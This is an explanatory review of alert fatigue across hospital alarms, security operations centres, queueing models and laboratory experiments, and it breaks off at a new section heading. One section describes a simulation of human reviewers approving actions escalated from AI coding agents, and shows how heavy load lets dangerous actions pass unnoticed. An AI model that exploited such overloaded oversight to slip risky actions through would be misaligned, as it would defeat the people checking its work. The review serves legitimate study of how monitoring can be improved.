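# Alert fatigue as evidence that human monitoring capacity can be congested

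## What alert fatigue is and when monitoring capacity counts as congested

Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to automatic warnings, which observers attribute to people receiving too many warnings or too many useless ones. Researchers have studied it mostly in hospitals, where bedside monitors and prescribing software interrupt staff throughout the day, and in the teams that guard computer networks. The findings also matter elsewhere, because much oversight, including oversight of AI systems, relies on a machine to raise alerts and a person to decide which ones deserve attention. If each added alert reduces the attention the others get, then anyone who adds alerts weakens monitoring for everyone who depends on the same reviewers. But if people ignore alerts mainly because the alerts are worthless, improving the alerts will help much more than adding reviewers.

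Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months, between 10 and 18 an hour for each nurse. About 85% were technical alarms, which sound when the monitor loses a reading, for instance because of a loose electrode. For each alarm, the nurse must decide whether something is wrong with the patient or only with the sensor, and whether it is urgent enough to interrupt someone else's care. Alarms are more frequent in intensive care. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 device alarms per patient per day, with more than 80% of alarms needing no clinical response.

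A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. One of its analysts might see an alert that someone has tried a string of passwords on a server. The analyst must decide whether the event has an innocent explanation and, if not, whether to escalate it to a more senior colleague. This quick first judgement is called triage. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied a nine-member centre at an American supercomputing facility whose network tools produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If nine people split those evenly and worked eight hours every day, each would have about eleven seconds per alert at the low end and two at the high end. Since 2020 a router has handled some of the alerts automatically, but plainly nobody reads them all. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected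 with a successful attack.

### False, useless and correct

Broadly, an alert is any automatic signal that prompts a person to look at something. Hospital staff usually call bedside alerts "alarms", and people who work with AI systems often call alerts "flags". A false alarm is an alert about a condition that is absent, as when a patient's movement triggers an alert for a dangerous heart rhythm.

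A non-actionable alert needs no response. It may be false, or correct but unimportant. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical devices, defines an alarm as actionable in *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) if a panel of experts would agree that someone must act to prevent harm, within the time the alarm's priority implies. An accurate alarm about a problem the nurse already knows of is therefore non-actionable. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, cite studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable. Their own labelling method is stricter than the IEC's. It counts an alarm as actionable only if staff intervened, for example by changing a drug dose, and excludes going to check on the patient, which the IEC's definition can include. Different definitions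 alone may therefore make the percentage of "useless" alarms differ between hospitals.

Security analysts have their own category of alert, the benign trigger, which correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may detect a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation has chosen to keep because an old system needs it. The 21 practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) distinguished benign triggers from false alarms.

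The distinction matters for the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, because that share depends on what counts as true. In the logs of Yang and colleagues, 49% of alerts were benign triggers and at least 27% came from real attacks that failed. The positive predictive value was therefore at least 76% if a true alert is one that reports a real event, but 0.01% if the alert must come from a successful attack.

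Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a detector or a person catches. A detector and the person who reviews its alerts have separate sensitivities. For example, a detector may catch nine attacks in ten, and a tired analyst may then dismiss half of those.

People most often confuse two other rates, the false-alarm share and the false-positive rate. The false-alarm share is the share of alerts that are false, or one minus the positive predictive value. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alert. Suppose a detector checks 10,010 logins, of which 10 are attacks. It fires on 9 of the attacks and on 100 of the 10,000 harmless logins, so its false-positive rate is 1%. The analyst receives 109 alerts, 100 of them false, so the false-alarm share is 92%. A vendor who advertises the 1% and an analyst who complains about the 92% are both right. If there were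 100 attacks among the same 10,000 harmless logins, the same detector would produce 90 true alerts and 100 false ones. The false-alarm share would fall to 53%, while the false-positive rate would stay at 1%.

Authors use "false positive rate" for different measures. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had to group under one heading rates that divide false positives by all alerts and rates that divide them by all harmless events. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) uses the term for a third measure, the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious. Percentages in this field are therefore hard to interpret without their denominators.

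Finally, an override occurs when someone dismisses an alert without doing what it recommends. This can be the right thing to do. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that clinicians often know things about a patient that the electronic record does not hold in a form the software can use. A high override rate is therefore compatible with excellent care and is a poor measure of fatigue on its own.

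### When attention behaves like a road

Economists call a resource rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others. A grain of rice is rival and a symphony is not, to take the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Roads fall between. On an empty road an extra car delays nobody, but as traffic builds, each further driver slows the rest. The textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, from CORE Econ, classes roads, parks and swimming pools as congestible for this reason, and treats rivalry as a matter of degree. (Economists also ask whether a resource is excludable, meaning whether anyone can keep users away from it, but congestion turns on rivalry alone.)

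Alerts use up the time and attention of the person who examines them, much as cars use up space on a road. Monitoring capacity is the number of alerts that a person, team or institution can examine properly in a given time. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive-care nurses, illustrates what proper examination can involve. It counted a response as effective only if the nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing the alarm without looking into it did not count.

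Suppose a nurse with no other duties needs two minutes to examine an alarm properly, and so can handle 30 an hour. At 12 an hour, a thirteenth barely affects the others, apart from an occasional wait when two coincide. At 40 an hour the nurse can properly examine at most three in four, and at 60 only half. Monitoring is congested at these rates because an added alert makes the nurse handle other alerts more slowly or less well. The nurse could also respond to all 60 by spending only a minute on each, but a study that measures only response times would not detect the resulting loss of quality.

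Actual monitoring capacity also varies, because nurses have other work, such as washing patients and giving medicines, and sometimes fall ill. One nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described having no energy for alarms during a fever. Twenty alarms an hour may be manageable one day and too many another, so a count of alerts alone cannot establish congestion.

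Crowding also doesn't delay all alarms equally, since people prioritize what looks urgent. In the Swedish departments, the median time to confirm a high-severity alarm rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while for low-severity alarms it rose by one second for fewer than five additional alarms an hour. This is roughly what one would expect if staff shifted the delay onto the less urgent alarms. The figures are consistent with congestion but don't establish it, because hours with more alarms are also likely to have more patients and sicker ones, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell true alarms from false.

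### Three reasons for ignoring an alert

A nurse who leaves an alarm unanswered may have had no time to respond. This is overload, in which responses worsen because there are more alerts than people have time or attention to handle. Ancker and colleagues describe it as receiving a large quantity of information with too little time or mental capacity to sort the relevant from the irrelevant. The IEC has a separate term, "alarm flood", for a period in which operators receive more signals than they can manage appropriately.

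A nurse may also have time to respond but barely notice the alarm because of desensitisation, in which repeated exposure weakens responses. The IEC uses "alarm fatigue" only for this condition, and adds that an alarm flood can cause it. Ray and colleagues define alert fatigue as the dismissal of alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant, without specifying the mechanism, so two authors who agree that a ward suffers from fatigue may mean different things.

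A third possibility is that the nurse heard the alarm, had time for it and judged that it was probably nothing. This is learned discounting, in which a person learns that a source is usually wrong or unimportant and gives its signals less weight. A Swedish nurse told Johansson and colleagues that the constant alarms lead to "the boy who cried wolf". Ancker and colleagues connect this behaviour with probability matching, the tendency to act on a signal about as often as it warrants action. Learned discounting need not feel like fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician said that staff did not rely on the record system's alerts because the alerts were not effective, and that "there's no fatigue involved there".

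Only overload is congestion in the strict sense. An overloaded nurse would have answered the alarm if others had not been sounding, whereas a nurse who distrusts the monitor would have ignored it even on a silent ward. Distrust could be counted as congestion in a looser sense, because every false alarm damages the credibility of later ones, so a noisy source eventually harms other users of the same attention. But this delayed harm is more like wear on a road than traffic, and the remedies differ. Adding a second nurse relieves overload but does not restore trust in the monitor, which better sensors can do without any change in staffing.

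The explanations can also apply together. Someone with too many alerts has good reason to start discounting the least reliable sources, which frees time for the rest. This is often sensible, but it becomes dangerous when a discounted source occasionally produces a correct alert about a serious problem.

### Telling them apart

All three explanations predict unanswered alerts, so the share of alerts that people ignore is not enough to tell them apart. Researchers can distinguish them by changing one condition at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own.

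| What changes | Overload | Desensitisation | Learned discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More alerts, same false-alarm share | Worse at once, if the load exceeds capacity | Worse gradually, as exposure mounts | No change |
| Lower false-alarm share, same number of alerts | No gain, and slower if real problems take longer to handle | Little change | Better, once people notice |
| More alerts from source A, source B unchanged | Slower or poorer response to B | No change for B, unless the two look or sound alike | No change for B, unless distrust spreads |
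| Time passes, same number and same share | No trend | Continuing decline | Decline that levels off once people know the source |

The first comparison is hard to make outside a laboratory. A hospital that lowers an alarm threshold gets more alarms and usually a larger share of useless ones, so either change could explain a worse response. Even when only the number increases, the cause can be unclear. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial of public health messages by Baseman and colleagues, in which the odds of recalling a message's content fell by 41% with each additional message per week. That could be overload or habituation, and only the timing would show which, because overload should appear in the first busy hour and end when the volume drops.

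Changing the share of real alerts while holding the total fixed helps distinguish discounting from overload. Suppose a person receives 60 alerts an hour, first with 6 real ones and then with 30. Someone who had been discounting the source should now respond more readily, while someone who was overloaded should do no better and possibly worse, because real emergencies take longer than a glance at a loose electrode. If responses improve, the number of alerts was not the only problem.

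The third comparison, between sources, comes closest to the definition of rivalry. If frequent alarms from an infusion pump slow a nurse's response to a heart monitor whose own alarms are as frequent and reliable as before, the pump may be taking up time the nurse needs for the monitor. The competing explanation is that the nurse's distrust of the pump has spread to the monitor. Switching the pump off for an hour would help to separate the two explanations, because the nurse would regain the lost time immediately but would take longer to regain trust.

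Tracking responses over time at a constant load helps separate overload from the other two explanations, because overload shouldn't worsen if the load doesn't change. It is poor at separating those two from each other. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The clinicians may have stopped noticing the alert, or they may have learned that it seldom concerned a suitable patient. Changing the alert's appearance but not its accuracy would help to decide, since responses should recover if clinicians had stopped noticing it but not if they had learned that it was seldom relevant. The alert's usefulness has to stay constant as well as the load. Of six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues followed, only the one for flu vaccination showed an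 early peak in responses and then a drop, probably because more and more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

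## What base rates, queues and shared attention predict

Simple models can show how many real problems would go unexamined even if reviewers never tired and never lost trust in a source. The inputs are how rare real problems are, how many alerts a team can examine, and the order in which the team examines them. The results are a baseline, because real problems that go unexamined for these reasons alone are not evidence of fatigue.

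### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of all events that are real problems. Let s be the detector's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Real problems that set off an alert then make up a share s × p of all events, and harmless events that set one off make up a share f × (1 − p). Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is true by dividing the first share by the sum of the two:

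positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its alerts are true. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase that share only to 9%, because it would add just ten true alerts. Halving the false-positive rate instead would increase it to 15%. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could fire on no more than about one harmless event in 11,000.

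Axelsson applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper's example is a site with a few dozen users, one security officer and computers that write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in 20 of those records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate (Axelsson's "false alarm rate") of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At the same false-positive rate, a detector with 70% sensitivity would still have 58% true alarms, so sensitivity matters much less than the false-positive rate.

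At one false positive per 1,000 events, Axelsson's officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson thought that such a low share of true alarms would teach the officer to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. This prediction of learned discounting does not follow from Bayes' rule, which gives the share of alarms that are true but not how people respond to it. Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, and relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships.

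### A fixed team and a growing queue

Nine analysts who each need 15 minutes to examine an alert can clear 288 of the 1,090 alerts from the first example in an eight-hour day. If they take the alerts in random order, they examine 26% of the queue and so, on average, 26% of the true alerts. That is about 24 of the 90, which leaves 66 unexamined even though no analyst is tired or careless.

If harmless traffic and attacks both grow tenfold, the detector raises 900 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. The analysts still clear 288, of which 8%, or about 24, are true. The number of true alerts left unread rises from 66 to about 876, but a manager who counts only the attacks found each day would notice no change. If harmless traffic grows tenfold while attacks stay at 100 a day, the analysts reach fewer than three true alerts. Axelsson expected something like this second case, because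 faster computers produce more records without attracting proportionally more attacks.

Buying another tool can also lengthen the queue. Suppose the organisation keeps its original network and adds a second tool, which monitors email and produces 1,090 more alerts a day, 1% of them true. The combined queue holds 2,180 alerts, about 101 of them true. The analysts, still working in random order, now reach about 13 true alerts instead of 24. Of those 13, 12 come from the old tool and about one from the new one. The second tool detects real attacks, but buying it has made the organisation less safe. This is congestion as defined above, and it requires no decline in the analysts' alertness or trust.

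This result depends on the analysts reading alerts in random order. If they read the first tool's alerts before the second's, they are back to 24. If the software could score alerts so well that every true one came first, they would read all 101 true alerts and have time to spare. Real scores are less accurate, so the table includes a rough score that places 80% of the true alerts in the top fifth of the queue, and assumes that analysts read that fifth first, in random order.

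| Order of reading | First tool alone | First tool, ten times the events and attacks | Both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24 of 90 true alerts read | 24 of 900 | 13 of 101 |
| Rough score | 73 of 90 | 95 of 900 | 53 of 101 |
| Perfect score | 90 of 90 | 288 of 900 | 101 of 101 |

The rough score triples the number of true alerts the analysts find, but they still find about 20 fewer a day with the second tool than without it. Only the perfect score prevents that loss, and even then the team runs out of time once there are more than 288 true alerts. Whether monitoring is congested therefore depends on how well the alerts can be ordered as well as on how many there are. The ordering can only get so good, because a tool that could perfectly tell true alerts from false ones would not send the false ones.

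People can do some of the ordering themselves through triage, but triage also takes time. If a first glance takes 15 seconds, glancing at 1,090 alerts takes four and a half of the team's 72 working hours, and ten times as many alerts would take 45. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), researchers often defend detectors with many false positives by arguing that analysts can skip most of them quickly, but nobody validates this claim.

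Hiring more analysts cannot make up for a false-positive rate that is several orders of magnitude too high, as a calculation by Erbacher shows. He estimated the staff needed to examine every false positive from a single tool on a large network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a volume reported in 2011. That is about 120 million packets, the small units in which networks carry data, every hour. If the tool wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it produces about 443,000 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handles 12 alerts an hour, the network needs about 37,000 analysts on duty at any time, or about 148,000 across four shifts. No organisation would examine packets one by one, and Erbacher accepts that grouping them into sessions would greatly reduce the number.

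### Delay begins before the limit

In the examples so far, the team receives more alerts than it can clear. Congestion starts earlier than that, because alerts arrive at irregular intervals and some take longer than others. Suppose one analyst clears simpler alerts at an average of 12 an hour. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from an alert's arrival until the analyst has finished with it:

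W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of alerts the analyst can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With 6 arrivals an hour, W is a sixth of an hour, or 10 minutes. With 9 arrivals it is 20 minutes, and with 11 it is 60. At 11 an hour, the analyst still clears every alert eventually and has a few idle minutes, but an arriving alert finds, on average, 11 others ahead of it. Clearing all 12 at five minutes each takes an hour.

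The same formula shows how much one alert delays the others. In an average hour, λ alerts arrive and each spends W in the system, for a total of λ/(μ − λ) hours of waiting and handling. If arrivals rise slightly, this total grows by μ/(μ − λ)² for each extra alert. Subtracting the extra alert's own time in the system, W, leaves λ/(μ − λ)², the total delay it adds to the other alerts.

| Alerts arriving per hour | Average number already there | Average time to clear an alert | Total delay one more alert causes to others |
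|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 3 | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 11 | 11 | 1 hour | 11 hours |

The last figure is eleven hours, although an alert takes only five minutes to examine, because a busy queue rarely empties and the five-minute delay passes from each alert to the next. This is equivalent to making about 130 later alerts wait five minutes longer. At six alerts an hour, the queue empties often and the delay soon disappears. Attention, like road space, is therefore barely rival at half load and strongly rival near capacity.

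These figures assume that alerts arrive at random, that one person handles them in order of arrival, that handling times vary widely, and that the rates hold long enough for the queue to settle. Waits are longer when alarms come in bursts, for instance because one failure sets off many sensors. Alerts wait less when several analysts share one queue than when each has a separate queue, because the others can keep working through the shared queue while one handles a difficult case.

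Handling urgent alerts first shortens their wait and lengthens the wait for the rest. Suppose 2 of the 11 alerts an hour are urgent, and the analyst drops everything else to deal with them. Urgent alerts then take 6 minutes on average, because the other nine never delay them, and the others take 72. The average over all 11 is still an hour. The Swedish emergency departments described earlier showed a similar pattern. This protects urgent alerts only if the software or the analyst recognises them as urgent before examining them.

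At 12 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing, so the formula no longer gives an average. Staff must then leave some alerts unread or examine them less thoroughly.

### Who bears the cost of an alert

Suppose different departments own the two security tools in the earlier example. The department that bought the email tool gains about 1.4 detected attacks a day, while the other department loses 12. If the email department now doubles its alerts at the same accuracy, its detections rise to 1.9 and the other department's fall from 12 to 8. Each step benefits the department that takes it and harms the other. Economists call this harm an externality because it falls on people other than the one who decides.

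Economists have studied this problem mainly in advertising. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, argues that as sending messages gets cheaper, receivers become the bottleneck. Raising the cost of sending shifts the work of screening messages from receivers to senders, who already know what the messages contain. When sending is cheap, a tax on it can benefit even all the senders, if they get the revenue back in lump sums or if they know well enough which receivers will be interested. Each sender then sends fewer messages to uninterested receivers, and the remaining messages get more attention. An earlier version names surcharges and auctions as ways to allocate attention.

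Anderson and de Palma's *Information Congestion* (2003, revised and published in 2009) describes the receiver's attention as common property that advertisers overfish. In the model, a person receives n messages and opens φ of them. All the envelopes look alike, so the person picks at random, and each message has a chance φ/n of being opened. A sender whose message costs γ to send and earns π if opened will send it as long as (φ/n) × π is more than γ. If postage is 10 cents and an opened letter earns a dollar, sending is profitable while more than one letter in ten is opened. If sending costs a hundredth of a cent, it is profitable while more than one in 10,000 is opened. Senders don't consider that each extra letter lowers the chance that the person opens anyone else's.

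Anderson and de Palma point out that Van Zandt gives each receiver a fixed capacity, which corresponds to overload. In their own model, the receiver decides how many messages to open, and opens fewer when the average message is less useful. This resembles learned discounting, except that the receiver cannot tell the sources apart and so discounts all of them together. A sender of worthless messages then harms the other senders in two ways, by crowding out their messages and by leading the receiver to open fewer messages overall. The second harm spreads to other senders only if the receiver cannot tell the sources apart.

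In this model, a small tax on sending helps if receivers leave some messages unopened. The tax drives out the least profitable senders, and if their messages were also the least useful, receivers start to open more. But if receivers open everything and would open more if they could, a tax does harm and a subsidy would help. Fewer alerts are therefore not always better, since a system that sends few alerts may need to send more if its reviewer has time to spare.

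Anderson and de Palma also consider receivers who sort their mail before opening it, throwing out what is obviously uninteresting and keeping the rest in a pile. The same overcrowding can occur within that pile, and their conclusions about taxes and subsidies still hold. This is consistent with the table above, where the rough score helped the analysts but did not end the competition between the two tools. The paper also describes a worse case, which it compares to Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. If the messages that earn senders the most are the least useful to the receiver, they crowd out the useful ones, and the receiver may stop opening messages altogether.

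The externality also applies to alerts, since sending one takes almost no effort and whoever configures it rarely loses the time it takes up. The case for a tax is weaker, because Van Zandt's argument depends on senders knowing more than receivers about whether a message is worth reading. An advertiser usually does, but prescribing software often has less information about the patient than the doctor has, so charging for its alerts might suppress useful ones along with useless ones. A charge or a quota should work better where the sender has information that it currently has no reason to use, such as records of which alerts staff have always dismissed.

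### Crowding in clinical alerts

The closest clinical counterpart to this economics is *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), which models an algorithm that prompts people to use a service with limited places. In one example, the algorithm gives 100 people scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which can stand for each person's probability of needing care. People ask for an appointment with a probability of 60% if prompted and 10% if not. The clinic has 20 appointments and allocates them at random among those who ask.

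The benefit rises and then falls as the algorithm prompts more people, even though nobody in the model gets tired or loses trust. If it prompts people with the top 10% of scores, about 15 ask, five appointments go unused, and the clinic sees just under 10 people who need care. Prompting the top 20% fills every appointment, and the clinic sees 14 people who need care. That number rises to 14.2 at 30%, because people with high scores make up more of those asking, and returns to 14 at 40%. If the algorithm prompts everyone, 60 people ask, the clinic in effect sees a random sample, and only 10 of the 20 people it sees need care.

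Chan and colleagues call this cannibalisation, where less valuable requests take places from more valuable ones. It disappears if the clinic can see the scores and always serves the highest first, and prompting everyone can then be the best policy. In their simulations, partial prioritisation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The order of service matters here as it did for the security analysts, although this model was built for hospitals and public services.

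They then applied the model to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of 85,160 patient stays in eight New York hospitals. In the workflow they studied, alerts go to a physician assistant who can check only a limited number of patients per shift. They measured success by how many patients who needed treatment started it within the eight-hour shift. By that measure, commonly used alert thresholds did up to 40% worse than the best threshold.

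A less accurate algorithm could also do better than a more accurate one. Chan and colleagues measured accuracy by the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. An algorithm with 0.806 on this measure beat one with 0.826 by up to 22.8% when each used its own best threshold. The measure averages performance over all possible thresholds, including many that a hospital with limited staff would never use. The patient records are real, but the outcomes are simulated. They show how much a poorly chosen threshold could worsen outcomes if staff respond as the model assumes, but not whether the hospitals lost patients this way.

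Shared attention also makes trials of alert systems harder to interpret. *Negative Spillover* (2023) discusses a trial that randomly assigned intensive-care patients to the usual sepsis detection, either alone or with a machine-learning alert. Deaths in hospital were more than 50% lower among patients with the extra alert. The paper raises the possibility, without measuring it, that the alerts drew clinicians away from the other patients. Suppose that 15 in every 100 patients in both groups would have died without the new alert, and that it only moved attention, so that 10 in 100 died in the group with the alert and 20 in 100 in the other. The alert would appear to have halved mortality, although it had saved nobody overall. A trial that assigned whole wards with separate staff to each system would avoid most of this problem.

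### When the reviewer gets worse with load

The models so far limit how many alerts people can examine but assume that they examine each one equally well. Other models let quality fall as work accumulates. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies this idea to people who approve the actions of AI coding agents, which are systems that can run commands, edit files and deploy software. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run automatically and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. If the reviewer has already handled ℓ actions, the probability of catching a dangerous one is

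r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to that point and then gets two percentage points worse with each further review. After 65 reviews, the probability reaches its floor of one in five and stays there.

Turan ran this model on 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, of which 83 should have gone to a person or been blocked. A dangerous action can pass because the guard never escalates it or because a tired reviewer approves it. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72% and let 22% through, while escalating everything let 39% through.

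These percentages come from a simulation in which no human reviewed anything. Turan states that the shape of the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers get worse with load. Turan chose the slope and floor of reviewer reliability instead of fitting them to data, was the only person to label the actions, and assumed that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. The model does show that escalating more can let more danger through if reliability falls steeply enough and the extra escalations are mostly harmless.

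The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the actions. An extra escalation does harm only by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, the extra ones would come last and could not affect the others. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, so escalating more would then never hurt. Sorting also removed the loss for the security analysts, but it is harder to do with coding agents, because an agent waiting for permission to run a command can't always wait until the day's other requests have come in.

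Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to FALCON, a system that decides whether an AI or a human expert should handle each case. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) present it in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their expert warms up before getting tired. In one version, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches 100% after a workload equal to 5% of the session's cases. It then declines along an S-shaped curve towards 70%, and is halfway down when the workload reaches 37.5%. Only cases that the expert handles add to the workload, which resets to zero before the next session, as if the expert had rested.

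FALCON takes both the case and the expert's accumulated workload into account, so it can send a hard case to a fresh expert rather than a tired one. On four sets of images it was more accurate than earlier methods, which assume that human accuracy is constant. But the experts were simulated, with errors drawn from the fatigue curve, so the comparison shows only that a system can exploit fatigue of this form if it exists. Zhang and colleagues base the curve on psychological research on mental fatigue, which makes a decline plausible, but how fast accuracy declines for any particular kind of alert still has to be measured.

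Both fixed capacity and falling reliability can produce a hump, in which more alerts help up to a point and then do harm. Finding a hump in a hospital or security team would therefore not show that its staff were fatigued. If only capacity is limited, staff judge the alerts they open as accurately at the end of a heavy day as at the start, and all the misses are among alerts they never reached. If reliability falls with load, accuracy on opened alerts declines too, and recovers after rest. A researcher could test this by placing alerts with known answers at different points in a shift, keeping the mix of true and false alerts the same, and comparing how often people judge them correctly.

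## Laboratory experiments on false alarms

Laboratory experimenters write the alerts, so they know which ones are true, and they can change one condition while holding the rest constant. The classic experiments vary the share of alarms that are false, which tests whether people learn to discount alarms. A few experiments vary how many alarms people receive or how much other work they have, which is necessary to test for congestion.

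### Responding as often as the alarm is right

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues gave people a tracking task while a detector occasionally warned of danger. Participants earned bonuses both for tracking accurately and for responding quickly to warnings, and had to choose between the two. According to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), they mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true and slowly when only 25% were. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties on offer. Participants who responded slowly were right to put accurate tracking ahead of a warning that was probably false.

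In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate at which they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If the positive predictive value is q, a person who responds to a blindly chosen share q of alarms is right about q² + (1 − q)² of them. When a quarter of alarms are true, matching is right 62.5% of the time, while ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time. But when a missed emergency is worse than a wasted trip, people should minimize expected harm rather than the number of errors.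 If a miss does harm M and an unnecessary response does harm F, responding is better when q is greater than F/(F + M). With misses nine times as harmful, people should respond to every alarm as long as more than one in ten is true. The best policy is therefore to respond to all of a source's alarms or to none, depending on whether q exceeds this threshold.

Manzey and colleagues found more all-or-none behaviour. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked the product, and they could not verify its alarms. The positive predictive value was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. By the second block of trials, the 10% group responded to about 16% of alarms, and the 70% and 90% groups responded to almost all. Individuals in the less reliable groups behaved quite differently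 from one another, although their average response rates resembled probability matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to practically all.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that participants could check the alarms in some experiments but not in others. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's review of his own studies, in which at most 12% of participants responded to all alarms or to none when they could check them, and up to 52% did so when they could not.

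The chemical plant experiment also shows that people ignore alarms even when they don't have too many. Every group had the same detector, which caught 80% of faulty products and gave false alarms for 40% of sound ones, and only the number of faults differed. By Bayes' rule, the group with 10% faulty products must have received about 42 alarms per 100 products, and the group with 90% about 73. The students who ignored the most alarms therefore received the fewest, which discounting can explain but overload cannot.

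### When people can check an alarm

Gérard and Manzey disputed the usual view of false alarms in a 2010 paper with the phrase "not as bad as supposed after all" in its title. They argued that people ignore far fewer alarms if they can check the data behind them. The second of the four later experiments tested this with 80 students. Checking an alarm took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do any arithmetic. Even in the group where 90% of alarms were false, students checked nearly all alarms, and nobody ignored 90% or more. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Students whose alarms were 90% true did so on only 87%, because they often trusted the system without checking. In a third experiment, with 60 students, lengthening the check to about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly.

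The checks took time, however. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students who could check completed about 61 arithmetic orders per block, compared with 75 for the students in the first experiment who could not. This comparison between separate experiments is rougher than one between randomly assigned groups, but the direction is unsurprising. False alarms did no visible harm to the handling of alarms because students dealt with them using time and attention that would otherwise have gone to the arithmetic.

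In the fourth experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave another 60 students a third task, opening and closing valves in sequence. Students whose alarms were 10% true now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%, although less busy students had properly checked the same alarms. Where 30% were true, students still checked most alarms. It therefore took both a false-alarm share of 90% and the extra work to make people ignore most alarms they could check. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the study of 138 undergraduates, likewise reports that the difficulty of the main task had a modest but significant effect on how people responded to alarms.

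This is better evidence that attention can be congested than anything in the classic designs, although the congestion came from other work rather than from other alarms. It also fits the earlier suggestion that people cope with overload by discounting the least reliable sources.

People depend on a warning system by acting when it warns and by relaxing when it is silent, which researchers call compliance and reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but they cite other studies in which false alarms appeared to affect both compliance and reliance. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) drew the distinction after an experiment in which students inspected simulated products with the help of a warning light. The students adjusted partly to how informative the light was, but they kept responding to an uninformative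 light until the end of the experiment. They found it especially hard to ignore when the display merged it with the information they needed. People who learn to discount a useless warning may therefore still give it some of their attention.

Reliance matters because designers usually reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, which produces more misses. When 98% of the system's silences were correct, students in the second chemical plant experiment almost never checked a product that had not set off an alarm. At 93%, they checked about 40% of such products, so a system with fewer alarms can create more work. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, also concluded that designers can be justified in accepting more false alarms, because systems prone to misses harm performance. In their experiment, having four false alarms for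 every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task.

### The same number of alarms, more of them false

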